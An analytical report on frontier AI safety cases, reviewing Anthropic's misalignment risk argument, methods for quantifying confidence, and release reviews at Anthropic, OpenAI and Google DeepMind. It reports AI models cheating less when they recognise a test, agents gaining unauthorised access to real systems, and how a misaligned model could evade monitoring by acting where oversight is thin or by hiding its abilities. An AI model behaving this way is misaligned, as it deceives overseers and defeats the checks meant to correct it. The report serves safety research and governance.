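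Anthropic acknowledges that Claim 4 has weaker support, because tests are more likely to miss misalignment that occurs only in particular conditions. Mowshowitz describes an experiment from the same report in which researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward. On impossible coding tasks, the model cheated significantly less when the researchers framed the task as a test for cheating. It often reasoned that the test called for honesty. In settings with no grader or reward, it still looked well aligned. A tester who used only tests the model recognised would have underestimated how often it cheated.

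For most threats inside the company, Claim 5 depends on four steps. A model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, many of its attempts would be in places that Anthropic monitors, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then prevent the harm. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of detection, the chance that 30 attempts all escaped notice would be only 4%. But Anthropic admits that its monitoring misses some work in ways that a sufficiently aware model could predict, and such a model could make all 30 attempts in the work that goes unmonitored. Mowshowitz also doubts that a catastrophic attempt would look different enough from the misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

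Claim 6 is harder to accept. Mowshowitz disagrees that Anthropic would be even somewhat likely to prevent harm from severe misalignment that was both pervasive and unknown, because the company's tests and monitoring would already have failed to detect it.

Claim 7 has little support beyond Anthropic's effort to think of further pathways. Preparing for eight particular dangers may not help a developer handle a ninth. Mowshowitz cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of the harm, including damage to OpenAI's own training process, was a side effect of what the agents were trying to do, whereas Anthropic's threat model focuses on intentional harm.

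Anthropic supports Claim 8 by saying that a capable hidden backdoor would be hard to insert and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. The second point is weaker than it looks, because someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause far more damage than they intended.

### Why so much depends on Claim 1

Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. Earlier models might then have hidden their misalignment while in use, and the new ones might have hidden it during the alignment assessment. Monitoring would also be less likely to catch harmful actions, which would undermine Claims 5 and 6. The arguments for Claim 3 that depend least on Claim 1 are about training, but even these rely partly on a Claude model, which Anthropic used to check the training environments for incentives to seek power.

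This dependence changes the risk estimate. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of Claim 1. If it is true, the reviewer thinks there is a 0.5% chance of severe misalignment and that 5% of the resulting harm would go unprevented. If it is false, the clean tests are weak evidence, so these figures rise to 20% and 80%. Multiplying the two figures within each case, then averaging across the cases, gives a risk of 1.6%. Averaging each figure first and then multiplying gives only 0.3%, because it ignores the fact that both figures are high in the same case. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false, so the reviewer would learn most from better tests of Claim 1.

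Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 is that the models did badly in tests of several skills they would need to hide misconduct. These include reasoning without writing it down, keeping thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. So this apparent trust argument depends on an inability argument, with the usual problems of null results. It also risks circularity, because a model that was very good at hiding things might hide that ability too. Evidence from inside the model helps because it doesn't depend only on what the model reveals.

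Anthropic has relied on similar premises before. A main claim of its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 was that the model couldn't undermine the alignment assessment. In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the model's deception abilities weren't strong enough to invalidate the evidence, although earlier versions had in rare cases actively obscured what they were doing. The first limitation Anthropic listed in August is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The others are that abilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale, that evaluation awareness could be more common than it seems, and that some context-dependent misalignment could be more harmful and harder to find than expected.

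### When "we would have seen it" is sound

Several of the claims infer that the models are not dangerously misaligned because Anthropic would have seen signs of it and hasn't. This inference works only if the misalignment leaves a trace, someone keeps the trace, and someone examines it in time and recognises what it means. Claim 1 mainly concerns whether misalignment would leave a trace that people could recognise, while whether anyone looks at that trace depends on the company.

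Recent incidents suggest that this can't be taken for granted. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking evaluations. It found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). One dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

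The first review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed some others in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff came across the missed transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents it disclosed.

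None of this required strong covert capabilities. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. In one case, according to the letter, the transcript, which nobody had read, showed Mythos 5 correctly recognising that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, and then convincing itself that it was still in a simulation.

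In Anthropic's defence, the incidents happened in environments built by an outside partner, whereas Claim 5 mostly concerns internal use. The company also widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The search found all four known incidents again, which serves as a positive control, but four is a small sample. At 95% confidence, this result is compatible with a catch rate as low as 47%. All four incidents also came from evaluations by the same partner, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds. Because the search began with signs of internet access, it gives good evidence about break-ins of this type but very little about whether a model is quietly doing poor safety research.

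The argument "we would have seen it" is therefore most convincing for conduct that is frequent, obvious and similar to something the developer has already shown it can catch. As with sandbagging, a clean record is much weaker evidence if a misaligned model would often hide such conduct.

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic had made this kind of argument a year earlier. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's deployed models would take misaligned actions that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. The full report by Anthropic (2025) focused on Claude Opus 4 and gave strong reassurance about plans that would require a model to work reliably and undetected for a long time, but less about harm from isolated actions.

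Anthropic defined the pilot's scope unusually clearly. It stated the conditions under which the argument would apply to another model, and found that Opus 4.1 met them but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. The 2026 argument covers more capable models and relies less on those models being bad at long tasks. It also separates the chance of misalignment from the chance of preventing its consequences, making it easier to see that both depend on the models' inability to hide. But Anthropic rated the risk only one step higher than in the pilot, at "low".

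### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice. In established industries, engineers start the case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and change the design to reduce the risk. AI researchers have concentrated on deployment, when a developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash during testing.

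The criticism bears on whether to use safety cases at all. Buhl and colleagues recommend them partly because they are common in other safety-critical industries. If AI developers leave out the methods those industries use, that precedent provides much less support for using safety cases in AI.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the better AI cases. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that some companies write a case before development and update it throughout a system's life. Anthropic's August argument uses evidence from training, and the company now reviews models before wide internal use. But that early review is short, and Mowshowitz notes that most of its evidence comes from older versions of the model. A deeper difficulty is that an engineer often knows which part of an engine prevents a failure, but nobody can yet identify the training decisions that make a large model trustworthy.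 Developers have to rely more on testing for now, and should accept that the resulting case is weaker than one for an aircraft.

Habli and colleagues at the University of York proposed a broader approach in 2025, called the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects technical evidence about the model with evidence about the people and organisations using it. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which includes examining the particular setting. For a hospital chatbot, this would mean examining how nurses check its advice as well as how often it is wrong. The approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model with millions of unrelated uses, but Anthropic's internal deployments are specific enough. The transcripts that nobody read are an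 example of an organisational weakness that tests of a model wouldn't reveal.

### Cases written to reach a conclusion

A developer usually writes a safety case when it already wants to deploy the system, so its staff may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, is a well-known example. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for about thirty years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. AI developers risk the same mistake if they argue that a new model is probably safe because earlier ones caused no catastrophe.

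Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has criticised AI safety cases for harming people's reasoning, and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does gather evidence throughout development, and that engineers already call cases that merely confirm a decision "paper safety". This is a good defence of the method when people use it well, but it is less help to a reader who has only the finished document and can't tell which kind it is. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but few studies have tested whether they do, so the wider evidence doesn't settle the disagreement.

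One remedy is to have someone write a risk case, the strongest argument that the system is unsafe, for decision-makers to read beside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected them. Rejecting risk cases as replacements isn't a strong reason against using the two together. But the people writing the risk case would need enough staff and access to compete with those writing the safety case. If forty people wrote Anthropic's safety case and one person had a week to oppose it, a weak risk case would be poor evidence that the model was safe.

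Independent challengers can do similar work, depending on what they can see. For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's fairly brief review of the August argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the report can check whether its conclusion follows from its claims, but they can't check for themselves whether the models are bad at hiding things.

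METR had more information for its reviews of automated research. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of its internal review for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned the February report. For the August report, METR saw extensive private data and was allowed to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on anything Anthropic had redacted. It found the February argument inadequate and disagreed with part of the August one. These reviews show that an outside group can work closely with a developer and still reject its reasoning, though two reviews are too few to show that access caused the disagreements.

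Anthropic also had Claude review the August argument. Claude raised a useful concern that training might have improved the models' results on the alignment assessment without making them equally safe elsewhere. But Claude's review can't serve as an independent check on Claim 1, because a misaligned Claude model that was good at hiding it would have a reason to approve an argument that it wasn't misaligned.

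## How much confidence a whole safety case can carry

A reviewer who is fairly sure of every claim in a safety case may still have good reason to doubt its conclusion. Anthropic's August argument has eight main claims. If a reviewer were 95% sure of each, and the doubts were independent, the chance that all eight were true would be 66%. Safety engineers have long tried to calculate how much confidence a whole argument deserves, and some researchers now apply their methods to AI.

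### The risk and the argument for it

A safety case can involve two different probabilities. One may be part of the claim, as in "the yearly chance of serious harm is less than 1 in 10,000". The other is how confident a reader should be that the argument for the claim is sound. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the second with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow, and 1 in 20 of their past predictions of sun were wrong. If that record is a good guide, the forecaster can be 95% confident in the prediction. The 95% measures how reliable the forecasting is, so it would still be a separate figure if the forecast were itself a probability, such as a 70% chance of sun.

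A developer can often gain confidence by making a weaker claim. "The model poses no cyber risk" is very hard to support, but the same evidence might give much more confidence in "the chance of more than $1 billion of harm is at most 1%". In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) often prefer to put such numbers in the claims, where the developer has to justify them with reasoning about the particular system.

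A safety case can set a numerical threshold for harm without giving a numerical confidence in its argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case for RobotCorp in which a numerical threshold replaces Google DeepMind's undefined "severe harm". The paper gives no figure for confidence in the argument because the case was still too immature.

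### How doubts add up

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The developer first builds an argument in which each group of claims logically implies the claim above it. Challengers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. The developer must refute each one, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining doubt poses a negligible risk. Until then, the challenged claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. Reviewers estimate probabilities only after this process is complete, starting with the claims that rest directly on evidence.

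If all n parts of an argument must hold, and their probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, reviewers can combine them in two ways:

- product: confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

Multiplying the confidence in each part of a safety case gives the confidence in the whole case if the parts are independent. Adding up the doubts about each part and subtracting the total from 1 gives a lower bound on that confidence, whether or not the parts are independent, although Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods.

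They tried both methods on a small piece of an expanded version of the cyber template, the claim that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, and staff must revise the safety case within five more days and shut the model down within another day. Each of these three steps needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence applies to real conditions. The claim also depends on there being no delays between the steps, so the argument has seven parts in total. Multiplying invented confidences of 60% to 90% in the parts gives 17%. The doubts about the parts add up to 150%, so the lower bound is zero.

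For a seven-part case to reach 95% confidence overall, with equal confidence p in each part, p must be about 99.3%. The product method requires p⁷ = 0.95, which gives 99.27%, and the sum of doubts requires 7(1 − p) = 0.05, which gives 99.29%. A case with 100 parts would need about 99.95% for each. Few people could honestly be that confident that executives would shut down a profitable product within a day.

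Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use. Both give very low figures for large arguments, and they largely ignore how the parts support the conclusion. They can also penalise care, because a developer who splits one vague step into five explicit ones may end up with a lower score. The newer method chooses the calculation according to what the parts do:

| How the parts support the claim | Calculation | Example |
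|---|---|---|
| Each step depends on the ones before | Multiply the confidence in each step, given that the earlier ones succeed | 48%, 81% and 56% give 22% |
| Each part covers a different share of the danger | Average them, weighted by share | 90%, 95% and 80%, for 60%, 30% and 10% of the danger, give 90.5% |
| Each part independently supports the whole claim | Multiply the doubts | 95% and 90% give 99.5% |
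| One part adds nothing to the other | Take the higher figure | 95% and 90% give 95% |

The first row is the shutdown example, before allowing for delays between steps. Multiplying is correct there, so the low result follows from the assumed figures.

The weighted average works if each part covers a different possible situation and only one of them will arise. If all three dangers will arise and failing to control any one would be a disaster, the chance of controlling all three is 68% if the outcomes are independent, not the weighted average of 90.5%.

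### When another line of support helps

The third row of the table comes from an example in which engineers check software by testing it and by analysing its code without running it. If they are 95% sure of the testing and 90% sure of the analysis, and the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the 99.5% by an assumed 90% confidence that the methods are different enough, which gives 89.5%. That figure is too low if overlap is the only worry, because testing alone already gave 95%. If the methods are either independent or completely overlapping, weighting 99.5% by 90% and 95% by 10% gives about 99%.

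A shared assumption limits the gain much more. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't write working exploits, and cites a clean benchmark result and a failed red-team campaign. A reviewer is 90% sure that each supports the claim, so if the doubts were independent, the chance that at least one does would be 99%. But both results assume that the model wasn't sandbagging, and the reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that it was, in which case neither result supports the claim. If the remaining doubts are independent, the chance that at least one result supports the claim is 94.7%. Further tests with the same weakness could not raise it above 95%, whereas halving the chance of sandbagging would raise it to about 97%. In Anthropic's August argument, the claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities is such a shared assumption.

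According to Barrett and colleagues, a second result adds most when it would be surprising, given the first result, unless the claim were true. This means its likelihood ratio is far from 1 even after the reviewer has taken the first result into account.

For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Bayesian networks. In their example, which uses invented figures, faulty software passes its tests 33% of the time, largely because the procedure for marking the results is unreliable. Testing only software whose specification is clear enough to test against cuts that rate to 13%. The example shows how assessors can use a network to see when they should look at the marking because more tests would add little.

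### The chance that the argument is wrong

When a safety case claims that a risk is tiny, most of the real risk may come from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard rule of probability, where X is the catastrophe:

P(X) = P(X | sound) P(sound) + P(X | flawed) P(flawed)

Suppose a developer estimates the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind that estimate is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw adds 10 in a million to the risk, bringing the total to about 11 in a million. If the developer lowered its estimate to 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 10 in a million.

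A chance of 1 in 1,000 is also optimistic for a long argument. Even 95% confidence in a whole case with seven parts would require about 99.3% confidence in each part. At 95%, the chance of a flaw would be 5%, and the total risk would be about 1 in 2,000.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful arguments fail. One estimate, from a statistical model, is that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Retractions miss many serious errors, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. But this rate is only a rough guide to safety cases, which may be checked more than biomedical papers or, if the developer keeps them secret, much less.

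Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle collider in Europe. They also examine the safety report for an earlier American collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which some people feared could produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. An influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year, but its argument had around 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw, more than a million times the stated risk.

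The argument did have a gap. It relied on natural collisions not having destroyed the Earth or other bodies, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been running for five years, and their new upper limit on the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. So a flawed argument for safety doesn't mean the system is dangerous.

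This makes P(X | flawed) important, and it is usually the hardest term to estimate. In the example above, lowering it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 brings the total back to about 1 in a million. Someone who distrusts a safety case therefore still has to estimate how likely X is if the case is flawed.

Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated risk is close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it should raise the estimate rather than lower it, because almost any other value is higher. They accept that their own reasoning could also be mistaken, but this changes little. If a report claims a risk of 1 in a billion, their method might give 1 in a million. Someone who thinks the method has only a 10% chance of being right should still estimate about 1 in 10 million.

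Developers can reduce both parts of the second term. If they make several independent arguments for safety, it is less likely that all of them are flawed. A later safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, had three layers of argument, each of which mattered only if the previous one failed. Developers can also limit the harm a mistake would cause, for instance by starting with a small monitored release. That may be easier than finding another flaw in an argument that several people have already checked.

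### Where the numbers come from

Reviewers can sometimes calculate confidence in a test result, but they usually have to ask experts whether the result will apply in real use. In the Delphi method, experts make estimates, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a variant in which experts first make individual estimates using a four-step procedure for reducing overconfidence.

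Barrett and colleagues had no experts available, so they ran a Delphi panel with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave 50 copies roles such as economist or policy analyst and asked them for probabilities. After each round, they gave every copy a summary of the answers. They stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less.

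The panel was validated on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were less extreme than those on Metaculus and better calibrated, meaning that they were closer to how often the events happened, even though the human forecasters could use more recent information. Disagreement within the panel also tended to be higher when its answers were wrong, though the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.053). But good calibration doesn't show that a panel can tell likely events from unlikely ones, and questions about world events are a weak test of judgement about AI safety.

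The panel then assessed eight defeaters from the cyber template. It gave seven of them probabilities of 62% to 73%, and the eighth, that models scheme to get round fine-tuning, 19%. Over ten runs, each estimate had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points. The method is therefore repeatable, but it may not be accurate, because fifty copies of one model share the same training and may all make the same mistake.

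*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) makes a more relevant comparison, using a model of ransomware attacks against smaller businesses. Simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of human experts' on average and always within 15%. But the differences carried through to the estimate of total risk, which may have been too low. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did, and their estimates didn't always rise when the AI could do harder tasks. Agreement with humans is an imperfect check anyway, because nobody knows the true risk.

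Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o-mini and might do much better. Jackson and colleagues report that participants at a workshop on AI risk modelling still considered human specialists the most valid source, though a scarce one. The participants thought simulated experts might supplement or replace them, but noted that existing forecasting benchmarks did not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

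### Whether to calculate confidence at all

Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), written for NASA, examined twelve techniques and found counterexamples to nine. One technique gave a system with 21 hazards a score of 0.80 for the sufficiency of its safety argument. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence on one hazard strongly negative, the score fell only to 0.77. But when they described 19 of the other hazards as one, without changing the system or what was known about it, the score dropped to 0.08.

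Another technique calculated 90.0% confidence that a system was safe when analysts were 99.9% sure they had found all the hazards, and still gave 86.4% when they were only 0.1% sure. Graydon and Holloway also warned of false precision, since a number can make a guess look like a measurement. Practitioners seem to share these worries. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively.

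Bloomfield and Rushby reply that under Assurance 2.0, reviewers would reject an argument with one badly supported hazard before calculating anything. Their method would also give almost no confidence in the system if analysts were almost certain they had missed hazards. These replies answer the counterexamples, but people must still judge whether the argument is sound, which is often the hardest part.

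It also doesn't show that the resulting numbers are reliable. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether the figures are similar across analysts and across acceptable arguments for the same system, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby instead offer derivations and worked examples.

The best reason to quantify confidence is that describing it in words can hide disagreements. Bloomfield and Rushby cite decision-makers who interpreted "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion. They also cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the seals.

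Numerical scores are therefore most useful for comparing two versions of an argument or finding the part that most needs work. An error that affects both versions equally may not change which one looks better. But if the same score is used to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, its absolute value has to be right, and nobody has shown that it would be. Barrett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after trying the method.

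### Which doubts to investigate first

Assurance 2.0 requires developers to deal with every defeater, but investigating them in a good order can reveal a fatal problem sooner. Barrett and colleagues would start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, then take those that could force the largest changes to the system or the case. They rank the rest with a score:

score = (probability that the defeater is right + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort

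Each term ranges from 0 to 1, and teams can give the terms different weights. In the shutdown example, one defeater is that new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks. It has a probability of 0.75, a gain of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, so it scores 1.38. Another is that executives under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. It has a probability of 0.65, a gain of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, so it scores 0.85 and ranks second.

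Adding probability and gain can produce bad rankings. With equal weights and equal effort, a defeater that is 90% likely but affects confidence by one point would rank above one that is 30% likely but affects confidence by 30 points. Multiplying probability by gain would reverse the order. The score also treats defeaters as independent, though one investigation may settle several. A team short of time could use the score as a first sort, then ask which investigation might change the release decision.

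### What to tell executives

The people who decide on a release may have little time or technical training. Barrett and colleagues recommend a graphic that separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement among outside reviewers and the numerical confidence. A short text should explain the ratings and define terms such as "unacceptable risk" in numbers of deaths or dollars.

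In their mock-up, the numerical confidence is low, and they expect executives to ask why. The developer should be ready to show which parts of the case lowered the overall confidence and how it combined the parts. The product method can give a long, careful case a low score, and an executive who sees only that score can't tell the case from a weak one.

Barrett and colleagues also advise stating a 10% chance of harm instead of a 90% chance of no harm, because the positive wording may encourage risk-taking. Giving both would be more neutral. They recommend testing the graphic on its intended readers, without its designers in the room.

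When the estimated risk is very small, executives also need to know what happens if the argument is wrong. In the earlier example, the developer could report a risk of 1 in a million if the argument is sound and about 11 in a million after allowing for the chance of a flaw. It should add that the second figure depends mainly on a rough guess that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 if the argument fails.

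## Release reviews and the comparisons they rest on

After executives read the summary of a safety case, they have to decide what to do with the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability, through internal and external oversight, among the elements that developers' policies share. The policies differ on who provides that oversight and whether the overseers can stop a release.

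### Who decides

At Anthropic, the central record is the risk report. It sets out the evidence about each model, the safeguards, the absolute risk that remains, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. Under version 3.1 of its policy, which took effect in April 2026, Anthropic reviews the report in four steps:

1. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders as well.
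3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, read the draft and the feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the Board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors.

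The Board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after two executives have made it. But when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, both bodies must explicitly approve the report.

Anthropic doesn't write a new risk report for every release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a discussion, often in the system card, of how that model changes the last report's analysis. A release may therefore depend on a full review of an older model and a shorter account of what is new.

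OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the record into two reports. A Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests, for which OpenAI has chosen in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, then either judges whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for slower tests, such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed it, a Safeguards Report lists each way harm could happen, with the measures against it, and assesses the remaining risk. The group can recommend deployment, propose different terms for it, or ask for more evidence about the safeguards.

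The group only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The Board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the Board can reverse it. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. This is sensible when a small fix would do, but it discourages the group from recommending a long delay.

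The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on safety cases. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company can launch it externally only after one of its own corporate governance bodies finds the safety case adequate.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main record | Risk report every three to six months, with updates between | Capabilities Report, and a Safeguards Report if needed | Safety case for each critical level reached |
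| Who can stop a release under the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the Board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or a designated person; the Board can reverse the decision | A corporate governance body |
| Internal use | Covered if the model could pose significant new risks | Covered for major new agents; extra safeguards at the highest level | Covered for large-scale use of models that reach the levels for AI research |

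The companies also differ in when they review internal use. Anthropic must cover in its risk reports any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research, and any other it thinks could pose significant risks beyond those it has already assessed. It has 30 days after reaching that conclusion to publish a discussion, by which time staff may have used the model for weeks. In later reports, it must assess whether such decisions still seem reasonable. Anthropic now also does a short review before wide internal use, but outsiders see the reasoning only afterwards.

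OpenAI ran more of the checks earlier for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and its use was then restricted for a period before it became widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Early checks are better suited to sabotage or a break-out than a report published a month later, because those dangers begin on the first day of internal use and the report can help only with the next model.

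### More choices than release or refusal

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic has to make a separate decision about each. The evidence about the model's abilities is the same for both. For Fable, which anyone can use, reviewers also need to know whether the safeguards hold up against people who keep trying to get around them. For Mythos, which has looser safeguards, they need to know whether Anthropic has approved the right organisations and whether those organisations can protect their accounts, neither of which they can learn by testing the model.

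OpenAI gave users different levels of access to a single model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, OpenAI said it would at first limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, then extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on November 5, OpenAI announced a separate model for security research, which organisations apply to use through the Daybreak programme.

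A developer can also choose not to release a model. Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, the internal model in its August risk report, so internal use was the only deployment to review.

Restrictions have drawbacks for both users and the developer. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to hacking. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

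An overhead of 20% is large, but much smaller than the cost of withholding a flagship product. Restricted release is therefore attractive, often rightly, because it keeps most of the benefits while removing much of the danger. But a company under commercial pressure can also nearly always propose some set of safeguards instead of withholding the product, so the review is only as strict as its test of whether those safeguards are enough.

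### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and its API (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The company rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the other ratings, which were "High" for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement, where no model OpenAI deployed externally had reached that level before.

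Under OpenAI's framework, a model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as at release. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

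The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework illustrated safeguards for the High level only, and the company expected to update it before any model reached Critical. It had not yet done so on August 7, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached the Critical threshold. Eleven days later, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

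After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the biggest on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

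OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt no longer applied because the safeguards were ready by the time it settled on the rating. But it worked out the safeguard standard and judged Astra against it within a few weeks, while the model was waiting for release. Its September account describes what the safeguards must achieve and reports test scores, but it doesn't include a passing threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra came to failing.

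The case for release covered two dangers, the first being that attackers would misuse the model. OpenAI relied on refusal training, classifiers that block dangerous activity, a search for abusive accounts, and the limits on advanced access to counter this. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts designed to beat earlier models. If it built the cyber set the same way, the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

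A refusal rate of 91.5% wouldn't be enough by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. If classifiers then caught 99% of the requests that got through, an attacker would need about 800 attempts for an even chance of success, which would give OpenAI much more time to notice and close the account. This argument depends on the layers failing independently, but a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals may also get past a classifier.

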